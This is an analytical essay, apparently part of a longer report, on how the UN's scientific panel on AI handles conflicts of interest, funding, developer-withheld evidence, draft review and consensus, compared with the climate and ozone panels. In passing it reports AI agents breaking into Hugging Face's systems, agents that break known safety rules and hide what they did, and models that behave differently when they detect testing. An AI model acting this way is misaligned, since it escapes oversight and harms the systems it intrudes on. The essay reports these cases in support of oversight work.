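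Industry experts probably did better on halons than on methyl bromide because their employers' interests differed. A company with a substitute to sell will contradict a competitor that calls the old product irreplaceable. Methyl bromide also had substitutes, but many growers thought none worked as well, so its users shared an interest in delaying the phase-out. Leading AI developers compete fiercely, yet they share an interest in light regulation and in having their products judged useful. A body that wants industry knowledge about AI might therefore learn more by adding experts from hospitals, banks and insurers, which bear the losses when a system fails, than by adding experts from a third or fourth developer.

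### Company employees on the UN AI Panel

Oweke counted four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members with primary posts at large American technology companies. According to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. A fifth member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that builds its own language models. So five of the 40 work for large companies that develop or sell AI.

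Several academics on the panel have commercial interests as well. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded the company Lelapa AI, and Román Orús, a physics professor, co-founded Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Short biographies list jobs but not shareholdings, so readers cannot tell from them whether a founder still has a stake in the company.

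Members have ties to governments too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch.

Non-profit work can also create a professional interest. Bengio, the co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer designs for AI. LawZero's case for funding grows stronger as governments take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously. Bengio also founded the institute Mila, which announced that several of its people contributed to the panel's first report. The rule that no more than two members may share an affiliation does not cover such contributors. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but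 a conflict-of-interest policy limited to company salaries would not address these ties.

Confidentiality agreements may prevent company employees from sharing what they know from unpublished work, which weakens the usual argument for including them. Oweke also notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Even an honest employee may be unable to tell the panel about an internal test that went badly. Employees can more freely offer practical judgement, such as whether a published safety test resembles what engineers actually do.

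According to Oweke, governments broadly agreed that the UN panel needed protection from large technology companies, even while they argued about protecting it from each other, but they did not exclude company employees. The EU has a scientific panel of up to 60 experts that supports enforcement of its AI Act. Under the European Union (2025) regulation that set up this panel, its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems. The five company employees on the UN panel could not serve under that standard. Conflicts of interest matter more directly on the EU panel because it can alert regulators to dangerous models, but its example shows that a large expert body on AI without company staff is at least possible.

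Before the UN panel existed, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which the core experts would have no direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could add at most three people with industry links. Limiting the number in each group makes sense because a member has far more influence on a chapter with eight authors than in a plenary of 40.

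The panel's published work does not look like the product of company influence, since its report warns about the concentration of AI in a handful of firms. Tucker and colleagues criticised the report for leaving out members' interests and the terms of donations, but said these gaps were not evidence of capture. They did find it awkward that the panel warned about concentration while taking money from three rich governments and a fund that originated in technology wealth.

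### Who pays for the panel and who staffs it

The UN General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. Its resolution asked the Secretary-General to provide staff within existing resources, and encouraged states, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions. The resolution's funding paragraph does not prevent an AI company from helping to fund the body that assesses it, and the only safeguard is that contributions must be public.

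Four donors have so far supported the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which comes from the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The panel's *Preliminary Report* names them and states that the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Readers therefore can't tell whether a donor paid for one meeting or most of the secretariat.

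The Omidyar money has attracted the most attention. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a September 2026 investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times (Ahmed, 2026), described close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The network also has views on international AI governance. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, co-written by Anamitra Deb, one of its managing directors, urged foundations to help create an international body for AI.

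According to the headline of Ahmed's article, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This admission is useful, but it does not show that a conflict changed a finding, and it isn't clear in which direction the money would bias the findings. A shareholder in Anthropic gains from a flattering report about its models, while a foundation that wants stronger international institutions might prefer a frightening one. The UN could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size and terms of each gift.

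This field has few funders, and its critics depend on them too. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath the article that it had received funding from Omidyar. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Both disclosures help readers judge the article, but neither makes its argument wrong.

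Staff can also influence a report, since they arrange the meetings and often handle the text. According to Oweke, governments wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat alone. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO. The United Nations also describes a wider role for the secretariat, including "other substantive support as requested by the Panel".

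Three people from the United Nations University help the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and to the university only for administration, which is a sensible precaution. But the panel's report also credits nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, and the page describes no similar reporting line for them. Three of the nine are from UNESCO, which promotes its own recommendation on AI ethics.

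### What members disclose, and to whom

Governments tightened the panel's disclosure rule during the negotiations. An early United Nations (2025) draft encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next United Nations (2025) draft required disclosure, both at nomination and throughout a member's term, and the final resolution kept that requirement. The final text no longer mentions "perceived" conflicts, which matters because the most damaging conflicts, such as those of the two pesticide company scientists, may be ones the expert sincerely considers harmless.

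The resolution does not specify who reads the declarations, whether the public may see them, or what should happen if one reveals a problem. The panel's statement on independence relies instead on members' pledge, as UN "experts on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This pledge protects against government orders but does not address financial interests, because a member who owns shares does not need instructions to know what would raise their value.

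Tucker and colleagues compared three bodies that handle declarations of interest differently. The table adds what each body can do about a known conflict.

| Body | Who sees the declarations | What happens if there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The author must resolve it or step down. The IPCC can tolerate a conflict if the author's contribution is unique, but must then make it public |
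| World Health Organization (WHO) | Staff before a meeting; participants and readers get a summary | Staff can exclude the expert from part or all of the meeting |
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database | Fixed rules determine which roles a person with a given interest may hold |
| UN AI Panel | The UN, at nomination and afterwards | No published procedure when the first report appeared |

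Experts may disclose more if their forms are confidential, and a scientist in an authoritarian country could face danger if a list of foreign funders became public. But outsiders then have to trust the committee that reviews the forms. At the IPCC, they also have to accept that the elected scientists who lead the work judge the conflicts of interest of authors they helped select.

The InterAcademy Partnership relies even more on trust. It asks the nominating academy to work through a checklist, because it believes the academy knows the nominee best, and does not expect to see the completed form. The academy does know the nominee best, but it also has the most reason to want its nominee accepted.

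Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish an itemised declaration of interests for each member, as the medicines agency does. This seems right for a body that assesses companies worth trillions of dollars. The UN could publish members' employers, shareholdings in AI companies, research funding and paid advisory work, and keep confidential their family details and anything that would endanger them.

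### Why disclosure is not enough

Readers learn from a declaration of interests that an author may be biased, but not by how much or in which sentences. People are bad at adjusting for the bias themselves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar, each with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

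Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure apparently made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, or made them expect the volunteers to discount their advice. The volunteers did discount the advice, but too little, so their own estimates were slightly higher with disclosure than without.

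The coin-jar experiment differs greatly from an assessment with dozens of authors, whose colleagues can challenge them and whose reputations last for decades. But the result does show that a public declaration can't be the only protection. The volunteers lacked a second adviser with a different incentive and a way to examine the jar themselves, and an assessment can provide equivalents of both.

Conflict-of-interest forms also miss much company influence, because an author who has absorbed a company's public story about AI has nothing to declare. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Attempts to shape the public story, for example by presenting regulation as an obstacle to innovation, were among the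 most common. The counts depend on what journalists noticed, so they can't measure how much influence companies had.

The same goes for academic training. In October 2026, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson criticised the UN panel's first thematic brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. The brief examined an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. The critics objected that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align the model with human intentions, when it should have asked more about how OpenAI had tested and supervised its product. The panel's framing might suit a member who works for an AI developer. It would also come naturally to a researcher who has studied alignment for years and has no financial stake in the answer, so nobody could tell from a register of interests where it came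 from.

### Recusal, mixed teams and pooled funding

Tucker and colleagues made five recommendations, most of which go beyond disclosure:

1. The panel should publish its method for assessing evidence, setting priorities and deciding what counts as consensus.
2. It should publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence people submit and its replies to expert comments.
3. It should present competing scientific views where members disagree, and use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is.
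4. Members should publish declarations of interests, and the UN the amounts and conditions of donations. A standing committee should enforce recusal rules and watch the balance of author teams.
5. Pooled or ring-fenced money should replace earmarked national donations, and a firewall should separate the scientific work from the UN's digital office.

The critics said the panel could carry out the first three recommendations itself and left the rest to member states and the UN Secretariat. The panel may be able to do more than that, since its members could publish their own declarations of interest now, without anyone's permission. The second recommendation carries the most risk. If records attribute remarks to individuals, a member from a country with a vindictive government may stop saying anything that government would dislike. Summaries without names would avoid most of that risk.

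Recusal means that a person with a conflict takes no part in the decision it affects. It works best when the interest is narrow. For example, a Meta employee can leave the room while colleagues evaluate Meta's safety tests. But Meta, Google and Microsoft also have a stake in what the panel says about open models, energy use, copyright and jobs, and an employee who withdrew from all of those discussions would miss much of the panel's work.

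The WHO's cancer agency can invite a specialist who has essential knowledge and a conflict of interest to answer questions, but that person doesn't draft the evaluation or vote on it. Company engineers could help the UN panel in the same way, and the panel may already consult outside experts informally. It would need to publish their names and what they told it. This public role is more honest than authorship under a pledge of independence, and it means the engineer doesn't have to vote on an employer's conduct.

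Mixed author teams help balance authors' opinions, which recusal rules cannot address. If one author expects AI to advance quickly and another thinks the dangers are exaggerated, each will read the other's paragraphs more critically than a sympathetic colleague would. The InterAcademy Partnership accepts this reasoning and allows that a person's strong views can be a reason to include them, if they balance someone else's. Each drafting group needs this mix, because having forty varied members overall will not correct a chapter on loss of control if everyone who volunteers to write it already agrees.

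Pooling contributions makes it harder for a donor to pay for a particular result, because no gift is tied to a particular chapter. The panel could also cap each donor's share, because a donor who provides half of a pooled budget can exert as much pressure by threatening to withdraw it as by earmarking it. Even with a cap, the panel would depend on donors' goodwill. The IPCC pools government contributions in a trust fund, but in 2026 its members still fought over the budget as part of a dispute about the timetable. If donors committed money for a full three-year term, they would have less opportunity to cut funding in response to an unwelcome report. Moving fundraising out of the UN digital office would also help, because its staff now both raise money for the panel and coordinate the secretariat that supports the panel's writing.

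## Selecting the evidence and reviewing the draft

Authors with no conflicts of interest can still write a weak assessment if they can't see the best evidence or if nobody outside the team checks their draft. The environmental panels have rules about both. The AI bodies have a harder job because they publish within months rather than years, and much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies they assess.

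### Which sources may count

IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed research, but they may also use grey literature, meaning reports from governments, companies, research institutes and campaign groups that no journal has published. The IPCC tightened its rules on such sources in 2011. Authors who cite one must judge its quality and, if it is hard to obtain, file a copy for reviewers to request. Newspapers and magazines generally do not count as sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and private messages from other scientists never do.

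A complete ban on grey literature would leave some chapters with few sources, because information such as the price of a power station or the terms of a national law seldom appears first in a journal. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk counted the references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment and found that journal articles made up 84% of those in the physical science report but only 36% of those in the mitigation report.

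If an AI panel applied the IPCC's rule against blogs literally, it would have to ignore some of the most careful work in the field. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes its assessments on a blog, and AI companies describe their safety tests in documents on their own websites. It makes more sense to judge a source by who was able to check it than by where it appeared.

IPBES accepts indigenous and local knowledge as evidence, though some of it may never have been written down. Under an approach its member governments adopted in 2017, authors hold workshops with indigenous peoples and local communities while they plan and draft an assessment, and they need a community's free, prior and informed consent before using its knowledge. A workshop of this kind had already taken place in Panama in December 2014 for the pollination assessment. Many researchers in this field,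 following Maria Tengö and colleagues, hold that each body of knowledge should be judged mainly by its own standards and then set beside the others. This approach is respectful and often informative, but it gives authors little help when a community's account and a field survey contradict each other.

The rough equivalent for AI is people who see systems fail in places where developers rarely test them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In machine translations into Tigrinya, "smallpox" has become "syphilis", and patients have been told that they received intravenous insecticides when they had received antibiotics. Any Tigrinya-speaking nurse could spot these mistakes, which a test in English would not reveal.

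The ozone bodies have the longest experience with commercial secrets. The technology panel can draw on what its industry members know about substitutes. Scientists long relied on a survey for the quantities of chemicals on the market. The main producers sent their figures to an accounting firm, which published only the totals, so no company learned what a rival had sold. Participation was voluntary, and the survey became less useful as production moved to countries whose producers did not take part.

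Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air, which did not require anyone's cooperation. Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, but air samples revealed an unexpected rise in emissions and showed that somebody was still making it. Outsiders have no similar way to examine an unreleased AI model without the developer's cooperation.

### Evidence that belongs to the companies

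The UN AI Panel warned in its preliminary report that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves, that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel used the same kind of evidence. They argued that its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", including scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and the estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. They objected that the panel did not say how it corrected for this reliance.

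The criticism is partly unfair. The doubling estimate comes from METR, which ran the tests itself, although it often needs a company's permission to test a model early. The panel also cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show what those companies have promised, and a company's own document is the best source for that. But the panel cites Anthropic's technical report on one of its own models and a blog post by Google's chief executive too, and its numbered references look the same whether the source is a company, a university or a court. A reader who wants to know how much of a finding depends on a developer's own claims has to go through 386 references.

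A dispute over Anthropic shows how much an assessment can depend on unpublished evidence. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and time with researchers, but that METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

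Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic left the highest-level conclusions intact but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The redactions matter because the public evidence is inconclusive. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but that other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who have only the benchmarks therefore cannot rule out a speed-up as small as 10%. METR's more confident conclusion drew on evidence readers cannot see, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

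A company's public summary can also differ in emphasis from its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. The two versions are consistent, but they would leave a policymaker with different impressions. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 2026 were low, but that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

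A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the unredacted report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. The company's head of UK and Ireland said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking Anthropic to show the committee the material in confidence, rather than publish it, by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A UN panel with no legal powers should not expect to do better than a national parliament that had to ask twice.

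### What a panel can do about evidence it cannot see

The easiest remedy is to label where each piece of evidence came from. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March 2026, it listed its public and non-public sources separately. The non-public sources included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). An assessment panel could label every important claim in a similar way, to show whether the evidence came from a company alone, from a company whose data outsiders had inspected, or from tests that outsiders ran. These labels stop a company's claim from gaining authority just because a UN document repeats it, though they do not improve the evidence itself.

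Confidential access lets reviewers examine material that the public cannot see. Anthropic began providing this access in a 2025 pilot, when it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR has still criticised the company's work. For METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company supplied the questions from a survey of its staff, which allowed METR to object to their framing. METR also objected to the survey's small sample and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

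The terms of an evaluator's access matter as much as its depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. That is reassuring about this review, but when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed. The November assessment had better terms, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before then and did not have that access.

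The UN AI Panel would have trouble getting the same access. Anthropic has said it worries that the information could help its competitors, and three of the panel's 40 members work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The panel could appoint a few reviewers without industry ties to read confidential material on behalf of the rest. It could also use the ozone producers' method and ask several developers to send figures to an accountant who publishes only the average. With only three companies, though, each could subtract its own figure and learn the average of the other two, so the method works better for an industry with many producers.

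Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on trusted evaluators. Financial auditors check structured claims against settled standards, but Cotra argues that AI companies do not make such claims about safety and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. METR's experience supports this point, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the team did not agree unanimously. When informed people can interpret the same evidence differently, outsiders need to see more than the evaluators' conclusion.

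Some secrecy is still justified, since publishing a detailed account of how a model helped to make a pathogen would be dangerous. Companies have a weaker case for hiding how fast their research is advancing. Disclosing this might help their rivals, but it would also help governments decide how soon to act.

Independent replication is the best remedy where it is possible. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open-weight model, but testing a closed model needs the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute in September 2026. However, a Foreign Office minister said in a written answer on 3 December that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the world's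 most capable models before their release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Because a company can decline these tests, they are not much like air samples, which researchers can collect without a company's consent.

Even with better access, an outside laboratory that repeats a company's test and gets the same score has confirmed only the score. The test may still be a poor measure of danger. The UN AI Panel noted that models may detect that they are being tested and perform differently as a result. Outsiders therefore need to design some tests themselves as well as repeat the companies' tests.

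When none of this is possible, the authors can at least state what evidence they could not see. METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The section on evidence gaps in the UN AI Panel's preliminary report covers questions that researchers have not answered, such as whether AI will raise productivity across a whole economy, but it does not list questions that a company could answer immediately by disclosing its internal records. Policymakers need to know which gaps more research will fill and which require disclosure.

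### Review at the IPCC

The IPCC reviews each main report in three stages. Experts comment on the first draft of the chapters. Experts and governments then comment on a revised draft, together with a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Finally, governments send written comments on the last draft of the summary before they meet to approve it. Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by declaring relevant expertise, so the IPCC also hears from critics it would not have invited.

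The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 review comments, or about 333 for each of its 234 authors. About 23,500 came in the first stage of review, 51,400 in the second and 3,000 in the last. Authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers after the report comes out.

Each chapter has at least two review editors who are not among its authors, so that the authors are not the only judges of criticism of their own work. The review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that the chapter reflects genuine disputes. They also advise on difficult points, but they cannot impose a finding on the chapter.

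The large number of comments does not prove quality, because a complaint about a comma counts as much as one about a wrong number. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and concluded that authors short of time might not consider every comment carefully. It proposed that review editors pick out the most important issues for the authors to address. The public record of comments also lets outsiders see whether the authors ignored a warning. For example, it showed that reviewers had questioned the IPCC's mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers before publication.

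This process is slow. Experts began reviewing the first draft of the IPCC's physical science report in April 2019, and the IPCC published the final version in August 2021, after some delay from the pandemic. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would grow between 15 and 110 times over that period. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's timetable would be describing obsolete systems by the time it published its report.

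### How the other bodies review their drafts

IPBES follows the IPCC's general method, with review editors, two main rounds of comments and published replies. It also takes drafts back to workshops with indigenous and local people, who can say whether the authors have understood them.

The ozone science panel uses a smaller and quicker procedure. It invites specialists to comment on the draft chapters, and many of them then join the authors for a meeting of about a week to resolve the remaining disagreements and agree on the summary. The 2014 and 2018 meetings took place in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets. Authors can ignore a written comment more easily than an objection made in person. But the panel chooses whom to invite, and it publishes the reviewers' names without their comments. This has worked in a field with a few hundred specialists and little public controversy. An AI panel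 that used the same procedure would face questions about whom it left out.

| Publication | Who reviewed the draft | Published comments and replies |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC report | Any qualified expert who registers, and governments | Yes |
| IPBES assessment | Outside experts, governments, and holders of indigenous and local knowledge | Yes |
| Ozone science assessment | Invited scientists | No, only reviewers' names |
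| AI Safety Report, full edition | Government nominees on the advisory panel, and invited experts and organisations | No, only names |
| AI Safety Report, 2025 Key Updates | Named advisers | No |
| UN AI Panel, preliminary report | Panel members; the published account of the process mentions no outside reviewers | No |

The full editions of the AI Safety Report get serious outside review. The reviewers of the January 2025 edition included companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as campaign and research groups. It is sensible to consult developers because they can correct technical mistakes about their own models. But since the comments are secret, nobody outside the project can tell whether a company got an unwelcome sentence softened. Publishing only the companies' comments would let outsiders check this, and would be far less work than publishing every reviewer's comments.

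The AI Safety Report team decided in 2025 that one report a year was too slow, so it published two short Key Updates, one in October on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. Readers know much less about how these updates were checked than about how the full reports were. But the full edition of February 2026 covered the same subjects, so the writers could correct an early mistake within a few months.

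The UN AI Panel had less time than any of them. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online in the three months after their first meeting. They described the result as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", so the consultation comes after publication. The text shows signs of haste. The reference list contains the 2026 AI Safety Report twice, under different numbers, and one article on medical translation three times. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the panel must have meant "unanimous". None of these errors affects a finding, but a careful outside reader would have caught them and might also have caught any more serious errors.

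Calling the report "preliminary" was honest, and a panel that had missed the Geneva conference would have had no influence there. But the label applies to the whole document, which mixes well-established facts, such as the concentration of computing power in the United States and China, with much less certain claims about how future systems will behave. The report doesn't help readers tell which parts are more likely to change.

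### A brief published at speed

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week. The brief covered that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel called it an "advance unedited version".

At the UN, that phrase means the editors have not finished with the text. It does not rule out expert review, and the brief may well have had readers outside the panel, but the announcement names none. It states only that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, which guards against political interference but does not show that the findings received scientific scrutiny. The editing was certainly unfinished, since one member's quotation in the press release contains nearly the same sentence twice.

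Publishing quickly had advantages. Heads of government were in one city, the incident was fresh, and the only explanation would otherwise have come from a company or a newspaper. The panel was also careful in some respects. It separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable systems, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

Other parts of the announcement went further. The panel found that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more worried about how developers train agents, because today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. It added that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The first finding is about one incident, the second is about AI training in general, and the third is about a whole approach to safety. The announcement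 presents all three with equal confidence, but one incident cannot support them equally, however good the other research the panel drew on.

A few weeks later, critics objected that the panel had neglected OpenAI's own conduct, which is the kind of objection a reviewer would have raised before publication. If the panel had shown these critics a draft, it might still have rejected their argument, but it could have explained why. By October, world leaders had already gone home with the first version.

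### Matching the claim to the review

A panel could publish some of its work quickly and limit its claims until others have checked that work. A scheme with three grades would be enough to do this.

| Grade | Review before publication | Approximate time | What the panel may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Panel members only | Up to two weeks | What happened, who reported it and what is still unknown |
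| Provisional finding | At least five named outside reviewers, including one who is likely to disagree, with published replies | Four to eight weeks | A likely explanation and tentative lessons, with medium confidence at most |
| Full finding | Open review, review editors, and published comments and replies | Four to six months | General conclusions, with whatever confidence the evidence supports |

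The grade would apply to each main claim, not to the whole document. In the September brief, the fact that the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems could have gone out as an alert. The finding about neglected cybersecurity would have needed outside reviewers, and there was time for that in the weeks between the incident and the General Assembly. The claim about current training methods should have waited for open review or appeared with only medium confidence. Reviewers would probably not have accepted the wording of the sentence about safeguards unravelling.

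Access to the evidence must also limit a claim's grade. Reviewers can check whether a draft follows from its sources, but they can't check sources that a company has withheld. If a claim depends on developer evidence that no outsider has inspected, it should stay at the lowest grade no matter how many people review the wording. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up could receive a higher grade because independent people saw the evidence, but a panel citing the estimate should state that it has not seen the evidence itself.

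The scheme need not weaken urgent warnings, which the body exists partly to give, because how bad a danger would be is separate from how sure anyone is about it. The body could state plainly in an alert that an incident might point to a very serious problem and that nobody yet knows how likely that is, as doctors often do when they tell patients about a possible serious illness.

The grade should appear in the title and in the first line of the press release, because journalists will ignore it if it appears only in a footnote. Alerts and provisional findings should also expire. The World Health Organization puts a review date on the rapid guidelines it issues in emergencies. A panel could do the same, and mark a claim as lapsed if nobody has reviewed it more fully by that date. Without an expiry date, the panel would have a strong incentive to publish at the lowest grade and never return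 to the subject.

The September brief could still go through this process. The next annual report is due in May 2027, eight months after the brief came out, which leaves time for an open review if the panel starts soon. But the members who would have to answer the comments have other jobs and are supposed to be writing the annual report in the same months.

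## Reaching agreement and reporting disagreement

Once the reviewers have commented, the authors have to decide what they are willing to state together. Most panels look for a consensus, a text that all or nearly all of the authors accept, because if a panel printed every member's opinion, a minister who can't judge between experts could pick the most convenient one. In the foreword to the IPCC's first physical science report in 1990, John Houghton cited a "high degree of consensus" among authors and reviewers as a reason to treat the report as authoritative. He also admitted that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions.

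Agreement among experts is evidence, but its strength depends on how they came to agree. In *Part IV* of their book on the IPCC, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) discuss three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The experts should share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence should support the same conclusion, and the people who agree should have different backgrounds.

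An AI panel can meet the last condition through its appointments, but the first two are harder to meet. When a model deceives its examiners in a laboratory test, some researchers regard the result as strong evidence about future systems, while others attribute it to the test being contrived. Much of the evidence also concerns models from the same few companies. Agreement on an AI panel is therefore weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among climate scientists, who can compare data from ice cores, satellites and thermometers.

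Competent people can also disagree about the same data. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same football records and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams differed only in how they chose to analyse the records, and a reader who saw one team's result would not have known how much it depended on those choices.

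### How the search for agreement changes a text

The easiest way to reach agreement is to leave out whatever people can't agree on, but readers of the finished report don't see what was omitted. The IPCC has sometimes omitted hotly debated items to get its main points across, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, an interview with the IPCC author Michael Oppenheimer. Authors may also drop a statement because they expect governments to argue over it at the approval meeting.

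Authors can also anchor on earlier figures, starting from an old estimate and moving too little when new evidence arrives. A possible case is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. An American committee put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC kept that range in its first three assessments. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, and settled on 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. But an estimate may stay the same because it is roughly right. In 2005 one large set of simplified model runs gave a probability of nearly 5% that sensitivity exceeded 8°C. The IPCC's 2007 report made little use of this result, and later evidence made such high values look very improbable.

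Researchers can also anchor on policy targets. In 2015, governments invited the IPCC to write a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Researchers had worked with a 2°C limit for so long that some experts doubted there was enough literature on 1.5°C to assess. The IPCC had to encourage scientists to produce and publish the missing studies before its deadline.

Scientists may also fear raising a false alarm more than failing to raise a real one. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and the hole did not appear. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, a hole comparable to the one NASA had warned about formed over the Arctic.

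Consensus also depends on who keeps arguing, so a diverse team can still produce a text that mainly reflects its most persistent members. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve meetings of lead authors during the sixth assessment and conducted more than 200 interviews. They observed that the views of established white men from Europe and America were often over-represented in the final report. Authors with less standing were more likely to stop pressing their views, because other responsibilities left them less able to continue. The researchers had unusually good access, but this is their judgement, as they did not count whose sentences survived.

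### The evidence for a cautious bias

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that these pressures lead assessments to understate risks more often than exaggerate them. They hypothesized that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and called this "erring on the side of least drama".

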